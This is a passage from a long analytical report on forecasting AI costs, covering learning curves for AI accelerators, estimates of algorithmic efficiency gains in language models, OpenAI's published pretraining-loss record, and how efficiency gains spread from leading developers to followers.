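Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran the same kind of test on learning curves, using 51 products. They based the learning-curve forecasts on actual future production figures, a large advantage that no real forecaster would have. Even so, these forecasts were only slightly more accurate than those from the time trend. When one method's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount.

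The reason is that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. If yearly production grows at a log rate of g with volatility σ_q, the volatility σ_x of cumulative production is given approximately by

σ_x² ≈ σ_q² tanh(g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which for small values roughly equals its argument. For solar modules, g was 0.315 and σ_q was 20%, so the formula gives a σ_x of 8%. The measured value was 13%, which is higher but still well below the volatility of yearly production. When cumulative production grows this smoothly, Sahal's identity nearly holds, and the learning curve has little information that the calendar lacks.

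Solar modules are a good test case because their price has fallen so far, from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. Using 41 years of data, Lafond and colleagues estimated an ω of −0.38, which is a learning rate of 23%. Cumulative production grew at a log rate of 0.318 a year. Multiplying the unrounded estimates gives a drift of −0.1209, close to the −0.1213 estimated directly from the price series. The learning curve and the time trend therefore produced almost identical forecasts, though the learning curve's range was slightly narrower.

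Farmer and Lafond used a shorter price record and a time trend. They estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, a probability that a trend line alone could not have provided.

The learning-curve forecast assumed that cumulative production would keep growing by 37% a year. To forecast the price on a given date, someone using a learning curve has to forecast production first, which may be just as hard. The learning curve is more useful for estimating the effects of choices, such as how much cheaper modules would get if governments bought twice as many. But those estimates are valid only if production causes costs to fall.

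### Does making more of something make it cheaper?

Production and cost are strongly correlated in many industries, but the correlation can arise without any learning. For example, outside research might make a chip 20% cheaper every year while manufacturers learn nothing from making it. If buyers purchase about 2% more for each 1% fall in price, production grows by 56% a year. Cumulative production eventually grows at the same rate, and an analyst who plots cost against it will find a learning rate of 29%. A government that relied on this estimate and bought enough chips to double cumulative production would expect the cost to fall by 29%, but its purchases would not lower the cost.

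*Bending the learning curve* (Witajewski-Baltvilks et al.) calls this problem reverse causality and distinguishes it from omitted variable bias, which occurs when an analyst leaves out another important cause of falling costs. The paper also reports climate modelers' standard reply that a forecast needs only the correlation. That is reasonable while the forces behind the correlation stay the same, but the correlation is not enough to forecast the effects of a subsidy or an export ban, because these policies change production directly.

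Research spending is an obvious omitted variable. A speaker at a workshop of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, noted that the cost of solar modules in Japan barely fell during basic research, then dropped quickly once large sums went into applied research. The speaker also listed cases where costs rose with experience, including the Lockheed TriStar airliner and nuclear reactors in the United States and France. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

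Economies of scale may also explain falling costs. A large factory may be cheaper to run per unit than a small one even without any learning. Nagy and colleagues tested a rule in which cost depends on yearly production instead of cumulative production. Its forecasts were clearly worse at short horizons but not much worse overall, and the researchers concluded that learning and scale probably both matter. Industries with shrinking output would best separate the two effects, but their database had few examples. A slump in AI spending would provide one. If yearly accelerator output halved, cumulative production would still rise, so the learning curve would predict further cost reductions, whereas the scale rule would predict higher costs.

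### Learning in memory chip factories

Semiconductor factories are one place where engineers can explain how the learning happens. As much as 90% of a new chip's early output may be defective, but with practice the defect rate can fall below 10%. If the usable share rises from 10% to 90%, the same silicon wafers yield nine times as many good chips, and the cost of each falls by 89%. At a learning rate of 20%, that reduction takes almost ten doublings of cumulative production. Eliminating the remaining defects can then cut the cost by at most another 10%, so this kind of learning runs out within each chip generation.

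Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured the effect using quarterly data on DRAM. Their data covered 32 firms and seven generations of chips between 1974 and 1992. They did not know the firms' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, using a standard model in which larger firms charge more above cost. With their baseline estimate of how strongly demand responds to price, a firm with market share s has a marginal cost of

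c = p(1 − s/1.8)

where p is the market price. A monopolist's cost would be 44% of the price. With ten equal firms, cost would be 94% of the price. The price would therefore fall by 53% as competitors arrived, even if nobody's costs changed. In the real industry, one firm typically introduced each generation and often faced up to 20 rivals later.

After this correction, the learning rate averaged 20%. Estimates from prices alone were 16% to 24%, so the correction seems to have made little difference. But Irwin and Klenow also changed how they counted experience, which moved the estimate in the opposite direction from the correction. They found that a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a chip made by another firm, regardless of the other firm's country.

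Suppose a firm has made 100 chips and its rivals have made 900. If the firm learns 30% as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own, it has the equivalent of 370 chips of experience. Doubling its own total to 200 raises this to 470, which is about a third of a doubling. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of experience, the firm's costs fall by about 7%. Most of the firm's knowledge has come from its rivals. Such spillovers also mean that a government that subsidizes domestic production partly pays for learning abroad.

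Little production experience carried over from one generation of DRAM chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found economically important carryover in only two of the seven cases they tested. When the 64-kilobit chip arrived, seven firms that had never produced DRAM entered the market successfully.

This finding makes long-run learning curves for chips hard to interpret. Lafond and colleagues' estimates for DRAM cover 37 years and many generations, and imply a learning rate of 38%, almost twice the rate within a generation. If factories largely have to start learning again with each new chip, much of the difference probably comes from new designs and equipment. Fitting a single learning curve across generations would then attribute to production experience cost reductions that came from the work of researchers and toolmakers.

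Even the rate within a generation is less certain than the average suggests. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend to their model, the average fell only to 18%, but the rate for the 1-megabit chip dropped to 1% and the rate for the 4-megabit chip rose to 32%. Output and time had risen together, so their effects were hard to separate. Irwin and Klenow also had no data on research spending after a firm started production. A later DRAM study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for firms that make several products. The effects were strongest early in a chip's life.

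### Applying the rules to AI accelerators

Accelerators have a short record, and Epoch AI's spending-weighted series covers only twelve quarters. If a forecaster estimated the same drift and volatility for the illustrative chip from just three yearly changes, the 95% range for five years ahead, using Student's t distribution, would run from 1% of today's price to about five times today's price. The forecaster could add older GPUs to get a longer record, but the further back the record went, the less its earliest products would resemble current ones.

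Fitting a learning curve also requires deciding what to count as production. Sahal's identity gives a rough learning rate for recent accelerators, measured against computing capacity. Epoch AI's figure of a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar means the price of a unit of performance falls by 33% a year. Global AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 1.7 doublings a year, and cumulative production has probably grown at a similar pace because most chips are recent. Dividing the yearly log change in price by the yearly log growth in cumulative production gives an ω of −0.33, or a learning rate of 21% per doubling of computing capacity.

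The learning rate is higher if we count chips instead of capacity. If the speed of each chip grew by 62% a year, as in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the number of chips only doubled each year, and the same price trend implies a learning rate of 32%. Neither rate shows that production caused the price to fall. The similarity between the 21% rate and Irwin and Klenow's average doesn't confirm it either, because their rate describes the production of one fixed design, whereas most of Epoch AI's gain came from buyers switching to new designs.

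Both calculations also use prices, which include Nvidia's large margin. If competition halved the price of a chip, someone fitting a learning curve with a 20% rate would mistake the cut for the learning from about three doublings of cumulative production. Irwin and Klenow could correct for shrinking margins in DRAM prices because they had data on dozens of competing firms, but accelerators have one dominant seller.

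The recent boom offers a partial test, since faster growth in production should make prices fall faster if the learning curve is right. Lloyds Bank's *Five charts showing why AI is here to stay*, citing the investment firm ARK Invest, reports that global investment in servers, networking and storage grew by about 5% a year for most of the decade before ChatGPT and much faster afterward. That category is far broader than accelerators, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of the change in accelerator spending than to its size.

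Prices have responded weakly, if at all. Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year since 2023 is only modestly faster than the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found over two decades, and the gap disappears if one calculates Epoch AI's rate from only its first and last quarters. Production may matter less than a learning curve implies, or costs may have fallen faster while sellers kept the savings, but price data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

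Learning-curve forecasts also become less certain when production grows faster than it did in the past. In Lafond and colleagues' error formula, the term for uncertainty about the trend is proportional to the square of the ratio between future and past growth in cumulative production. If growth tripled, this term would be nine times as large. For the illustrative chip with its ten-year record, the standard deviation would rise from 0.55 to 1.05.

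If growth in cumulative capacity instead slowed from 3.3-fold a year to one doubling a year, the two rules would give very different forecasts. After five years, a time trend of 33% annual declines would put the price of a unit of performance at 14% of today's level, while a learning curve with a 21% learning rate would put it at 31%. The accelerator data are consistent with both rules, so a careful forecaster would report both numbers.

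Trends can also break because one component of cost stops falling. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traces the cost of American coal power back to 1882. The cost of building a plant fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and has been roughly flat since. The price of coal fluctuated without any long-term trend. Even if construction got cheaper again, coal prices would set a floor under the cost of coal power.

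Suppose that $80 of a $100 computing cost falls by 30% a year and the other $20 stays constant. The total falls by 24% in the first year, and extending that rate for ten years would give a cost of about $6. The actual cost would be about $22, including the constant $20. High-bandwidth memory, which makes up almost half of the B200's production cost, could similarly slow the decline in total cost if its price stayed high. A forecaster who projected each component separately would notice the slowdown much sooner than one who extended the total.

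### A learning rate of 54%?

In a May 2026 panel transcript from the Milken Institute (2026), an economic think tank, one speaker applied Wright's law to AI hardware and software combined. The speaker said costs fall 54% with each cumulative doubling, well over twice Irwin and Klenow's average for memory chips. The speaker described the measure as "data per unit of a computing power," so it is unclear what is doubling.

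Combining two trends can give a similar number. Epoch AI's figures imply that hardware gets 33% cheaper a year per unit of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, based on the falling price of using open-weight models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given result by about 78% a year. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, the cost falls 58% with each doubling of capacity.

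This calculation does not require chip production to improve algorithms. About three-quarters of the combined decline, measured in logarithms, comes from software. If a shortage slowed chip production, a forecaster using the 54% rate would expect the whole decline to slow proportionally. But researchers could keep finding better algorithms, though they might have less compute for experiments.

The combined rate therefore plausibly describes recent years but is a poor guide to chip prices. After five doublings, a 54% learning rate would leave the cost at 2% of its starting level, compared with 31% at the 21% rate for hardware alone. Most of that gap depends on whether algorithms keep improving threefold a year.

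## How fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

Threefold a year is one of many estimates, which range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold. The data are poor, but researchers disagree mostly because they are measuring different things.

### A scaling law that shifts with time

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and work through problems, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Most research on algorithmic progress covers only pretraining, because it has a simple measure of success called the loss. This is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 5% chance would have a loss of 3.0. Researchers also report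 perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or 20 in this case.

Loss falls predictably as models grow. A scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 gives it as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants, which researchers estimate from training runs. Training takes roughly 6ND operations.

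This law describes a single training method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, added time to it by treating each year of research as if it enlarged the model and the dataset:

N_eff = N e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the growth rates to estimate. Putting N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law predicts any model's loss from its size, amount of training data and publication year. If a 2020 model predicts text better than a 2016 model with the same N and D, the fit attributes the difference to better algorithms.

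Training compute is proportional to model size (N) times the amount of training data (D), so the growth rates of effective size and effective data add. If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data doubled every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The compute needed to reach a given loss would then halve every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard sets of text. About 231 of the models, from 2012 to 2023, had enough information to use. The researchers tried around 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.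 Growth in compute still improved performance more than better algorithms did.

Ho and colleagues assumed that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute for large and small models. They also tried versions in which the exponents differed or changed over time, and these predicted the models left out of the fit almost as well. The historical data therefore could not show whether small developers benefited as much as large ones.

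Another weakness is that the fit estimates the effect of extra compute by comparing models from the same period, whose developers may also differ in skill. Suppose algorithms triple compute efficiency every year while training compute grows fourfold. If a developer with ten times the compute also tends to have algorithms twice as efficient, a tenfold increase in compute will appear to improve performance as much as a twentyfold increase actually does. The fit then attributes too much of each year's improvement to compute and estimates algorithmic progress at only 1.7-fold a year. If the developer with more compute instead tends to have algorithms half as efficient, the estimate is 8.7-fold.

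Parker Whitfill made this argument about observational bias in 2025. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that correcting for this bias might reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. But the direction of the bias is hard to know, because the richest labs may have the best secret methods, while developers with little compute have the most reason to use it efficiently.

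### Testing the innovations directly

Experiments avoid this problem because a researcher can train models with and without an innovation and change nothing else. Gundlach and colleagues did this for several components of a small language model and expressed each result as a compute-equivalent gain. A method with a gain of 3 uses a third of the old method's compute to reach the same loss.

Most of the changes gave gains of less than twofold. Multiplied together, the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. When the researchers combined the changes, they measured only a 7.9-fold improvement, presumably because some of the changes fix the same problems. The total rose to about 76-fold when they included published estimates for three things they had not tested: better datasets, better splitting of text into tokens, and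 mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. They calculate that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold improvement.

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the size of training runs could explain the missing factor of 290. They trained LSTMs and transformers, the design that replaced LSTMs after 2017, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew with scale because its loss fell more steeply as compute increased.

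To see why, write the avoidable part of the loss as kC^(−s), where C is compute and s is the slope of the curve. If the new design has a steeper slope than the old one, its compute-equivalent gain is proportional to

C^(1 − s_old/s_new)

If the slope ratio were 0.75, a hypothetical value, the efficiency gain would grow with the fourth root of compute. A design that is 10 times as efficient at 10^16 FLOP would be 100 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 1,000 times as efficient at 10^24 FLOP.

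The other scale-dependent change concerned how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. A 2020 scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues favored bigger models, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers should increase both equally. The mistake cost little in small training runs but more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all the gains to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

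| Source of the gain | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law. Developers of small models therefore gained far less from a decade of research than developers at the frontier.

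The extrapolation covers roughly five orders of magnitude. If the gain in the invented example grew with C^0.20 instead of C^0.25, it would increase 10-fold over that range instead of 18-fold. LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data or many small innovations that the experiments missed could explain the difference.

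### Progress compared with what?

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but the rate of progress is zero relative to an ordinary transformer, because it is always twice as efficient as one. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artifact of this kind, because researchers kept counting new benefits from one old invention.

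Scale dependence matters a great deal for the access effect, in which a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. The switch to transformers greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss, but only once. A 2023 developer using the same transformer and data as a 2018 developer would have needed just as much compute to reach that loss. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM at larger scales did not help a small group waiting for a particular capability to become affordable.

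Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses a projection by Gundlach and colleagues, which runs to 2025, to estimate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the path that frontier developers took, but only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute came from the switch to transformers. Forethought adds that the gain from mixture-of-experts designs may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a constant factor of 2, but two other papers estimate a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP.

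Davidson (2026) replies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the distortion is small for AI companies, which probably measure their progress every few months. A company that compares this quarter's method with last quarter's at its current scale does not count the old advantage over LSTMs again. The criticism therefore applies much more to decade-long studies of published models than to companies' internal figures.

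Internal figures can have a different flaw, double counting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress, including running models more efficiently on hardware, was about fourfold a year. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, suspects that this figure double counts some gains. Suppose a company buys more chips, but problems connecting them mean it can use only 40% of their peak speed, down from 60%. If its engineers then get back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. A forecaster who multiplied that gain by the growth in chips would count the same improvement twice.

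### How much comes from better data

Loss is a poor measure of improvements in training data, because a new dataset may lower the loss on a test text simply by resembling that text more closely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, therefore used benchmarks, mostly easy multiple-choice questions. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with different combinations of the two.

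At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. On a log scale, two-thirds of the total came from data. These results are more encouraging for small developers than the experiments on model design, because anyone could download these datasets. Small developers would still lack the private data that leading companies pay experts to write.

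Byrnes made a rougher check using nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Seven years later, training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware and guesses that the rest came from better learning algorithms (a factor of 5), software optimization (2.5) and data (8). Without the hardware gain, the cost fell about 100-fold, which is also 1.9-fold a year. The agreement with Patel and Han may be partly luck, but both comparisons suggest that small models trained from scratch have improved by closer to twofold than threefold a year.

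### Catching up with an existing model

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) asked how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once some developer has reached it. This rate, called catch-up progress, includes gains from post-training and from anything that later developers learn from earlier models.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index of ten benchmarks, and proceeded as follows:

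1. Choose a threshold on the index, such as 20 points.
2. List every model that reaches it, in order of release.
3. Keep only the models that used less training compute than all the earlier ones on the list.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time. Its slope is the rate of catch-up progress at that threshold.
5. Repeat for the other thresholds and average the slopes.

For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute a year. A subjectively weighted average gave 57-fold, which is the source of the "60×" in the title. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the Chinese company's older Qwen2.5-72B, released about 7.5 months earlier, with a tenth of the training compute. That is a reduction of about 40-fold a year, which falls between the two estimates.

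Results for single thresholds ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest figure comes from the 45-point threshold, where six models set records within seven months. Without that threshold, the weighted average would fall from 57-fold to about 25-fold, while the median would barely change.

The method also tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. Suppose that algorithms did not improve, that ten developers each needed the same compute, and that each estimate was typically off by a factor of two. The lowest of the ten estimates would be about 2.9 times too low on average, so algorithms would seem to have improved almost threefold. Scher found such errors in early versions of the analysis, which had produced rates as high as 200-fold.

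A commenter on the post objected that the results depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have been trained with a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

Other objections were harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly train for benchmarks, and some test questions leak into training data. Newer models also get better scores by reasoning at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Scher replied that running a model usually costs too little to stop a malicious actor, citing a study in which each successful cyberattack program cost about $24 to develop.

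Despite these disputes, Scher and the commenter largely agreed on the rate. The commenter thought threefold was too low for catch-up progress and expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall 13-fold over the following year. Scher expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### How the estimates fit together

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Models | Reduction in compute per year |
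|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss | Published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss | Small experiments, extrapolated to the 2023 frontier | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Benchmarks | New training runs at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Scher | Benchmarks | Released models that set efficiency records, 2023–2025 | 16- to 57-fold |

Post-training probably explains much of the gap between Scher's rates and the others. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A tenfold gain over the roughly two years of Scher's data, combined with Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold a year, would give about 9-fold a year. But developers can make that move only once, so a forecast that extends the 9-fold rate assumes that another innovation will bring a similar gain.

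Distillation also adds to the catch-up rate. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^26 FLOP and then uses its answers to train a small one with 10^23. If the small model matched the large one, Scher's method would record a thousandfold improvement, though nobody could have trained the small model with so little compute if the large one didn't exist. Counting this gain is correct when forecasting who can obtain a capability, as long as followers have access to a suitable teacher model, but it would be a serious mistake when forecasting how fast the best models will improve.

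The uncertainty remains large even after allowing for these differences. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. It also notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

### OpenAI's loss record

Nearly all of these estimates predate 2026, and OpenAI has since released data suggesting that pretraining has sped up. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of the company's models before post-training, measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), while a model that produced major results in mathematics reached about 0.76.

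Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the 13 models for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year afterward, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% per year before the change and 17% per year after it.

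Under a standard scaling law, loss falls by slightly less each year when effective compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows at a steady rate. The steeper decline is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's effective compute grew much faster in 2026. The loss record doesn't include the compute used for each model, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from algorithms.

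Even the growth in effective compute is hard to calculate, because it depends on how much of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose loss falls from 0.90 to 0.744 in a year, and its avoidable part declines with compute at an exponent of 0.1, close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Effective compute must have grown 6.7-fold if all of the loss is avoidable, but 140-fold if a loss of 0.5 is unavoidable. A developer who had used ten times as much actual compute would have become a third less efficient in the first case and 14 times more efficient in the second.

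A sudden fall in loss may also reflect progress that a company had accumulated earlier. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its model of around March 2026 then combined two years of research, and the company had plenty of room to increase compute. If this is right, the rate since February is faster than the underlying trend. Over the whole four-year record, loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate.

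The measurements may be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the same text takes 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even when the model predicts the text equally well. If the measurements weren't corrected for this change, it could have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4. It would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenization again.

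Loss also leaves out post-training, as Kaplan (2026) emphasized in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when publishing a similar record for Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores differed widely, at 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that benchmark scores for open-weight reasoning models built on base models of equal perplexity still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models.

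OpenAI's loss shows a break in trend that does not appear in two broad capability indexes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that the discrepancy arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Until someone explains it, forecasters have little reason to multiply any yearly rate of algorithmic progress by seven.

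### Choosing a rate for a forecast

In the earlier example of a dangerous model, a small group could afford only a thousandth of the compute it needed. If the group had to train the model from scratch, with public methods and data and no stronger model to learn from, the best guide to how fast that need would shrink is the rate for small models, 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the group would wait almost 11 years to afford the training if chips got no cheaper.

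A group that can learn from stronger models should expect catch-up progress instead. For a forecast of several years, Scher's most reliable series is probably the one for the 20-point threshold. It covers 28 months and starts with GPT-4, which was probably the first model to reach that level. In that series, the compute needed fell 8.6-fold a year, which would cut the wait to 3.2 years. Scher's central forecast of a 20-fold fall a year gives a wait of 2.3 years, with an 80% interval of 1.3 to 10 years. A government preparing defenses should plan for the short end of that range, because being late would do more harm than being early.

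For frontier models, a forecaster can start with a 2- to 3-fold yearly gain in pretraining efficiency, multiply it by the expected growth in compute, and treat post-training separately. A forecast of slower compute growth should also assume slower algorithmic progress. If a chip shortage or regulation stopped training runs from growing, methods that help more at larger scales would stop gaining value, and researchers would find it harder to discover new methods that work only in large runs.

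Forethought argues that a legal limit on training compute would stay effective longer than a steady threefold rate implies, because much of the past progress depended on larger training runs. But a limit on pretraining would not stop developers from improving models through post-training or distillation. A regulator who wants to know when models below the limit will match today's best should use the catch-up rate, even if pretraining methods have stopped improving.

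## How efficiency gains pass from leading developers to others

Followers can catch up faster than the frontier advances because they don't have to rediscover everything. They can learn a leader's method, obtain the trained model, or pay to use it. A developer who knows the method still has to pay for training. Someone who has the model's weights (its trained parameters) needs only enough hardware to run the model. A paying customer needs no AI hardware but depends on the provider's prices and terms.

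### Papers, software and staff

A published paper spreads a method but usually omits some of the details that made it work. Followers sometimes need very little information, and once one developer has shown that something is possible, they know it is worth the effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

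Followers still have to find out what works through their own experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they are not just copying finished methods. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

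Software libraries spread a method as working code, so developers can benefit from it without understanding how it works. In May 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues released FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a transformer relates the tokens in a text to one another. PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models, included it ten months later in version 2.0. But the original code ran only on Nvidia GPUs, so owners of other accelerators had to wait for someone to rewrite it.

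Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which promising ideas failed. But researchers also move to the leading developers, which can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI therefore doubts that hiring and copying can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute.

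### Two innovations that spread at different speeds

A published method may still spread slowly. In January 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google described a large language model built as a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. Google applied the idea to very large transformers in 2020 and 2021. The French company Mistral released the first popular open-weight model of this kind, Mixtral 8x7B, in December 2023, almost seven years after the paper, and DeepSeek's V3 followed a year later.

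By November 2025, mixture-of-experts models made up much of the open-weight frontier at moderate and high prices, according to *The Price of Progress*. Ordinary designs were still more cost-efficient at the lowest accuracy levels. Mixture-of-experts models have extra communication overhead and seem to work poorly when each expert is very small, so most developers probably had little reason to switch until they were training large models.

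Reasoning models spread much faster, although OpenAI published little about how it had trained the first ones. Its o1-mini came out in September 2024 and scored 60% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 along with smaller models distilled from it, one of which scored 62%. A distilled model with only 8 billion parameters followed in May 2025, less than nine months after o1-mini. In data collected by Epoch AI, it scored within one point of o1-mini on GPQA-Diamond, a broader knowledge test and an index of several benchmarks. Developers could add reasoning to models they already had, and after R1's release they could also use a reasoning model to write their training examples.

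### Weights, outputs and hosted models

An open-weight release gives users the finished model but usually not what they would need to make another. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Users need suitable hardware and must accept the license, but the main obstacle to access is that a developer may choose not to release the weights.

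Companies often change their minds about whether to release their models openly. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote an essay favoring open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next models closed at first. Baidu, a Chinese search company, moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's R1 succeeded. Developers can also release a model in stages. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, announced its GLM-5.3 model but held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety checks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

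Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities to another model without access to its weights, and it needs little data compared with pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Some abilities transfer much better than others. R1 scored 97% on a mathematics test and 72% on GPQA-Diamond, while a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 93% and 49%.

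Followers need their own reinforcement learning to build broad reasoning skills, and leaders can withhold their strongest models. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but does not eliminate it.

Hosted access gives customers only the use of a model. It is the quickest channel because a customer can start within minutes, but the provider can withdraw the model at any time.

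### How long a smaller developer has to wait

Two numbers give an estimate of how long a developer with less money needs to match a leader's existing model. The first is R, the leader's training budget divided by the follower's. The second is G, the factor by which compute investment efficiency grows each year. Each year, better chips multiply the operations per dollar by h, and better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of a, so G = h × a.

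After t years, each dollar achieves as much as G^t dollars did when the leader trained its model. The follower catches up when this gain makes up for the smaller budget, so that G^t = R. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln R / ln G

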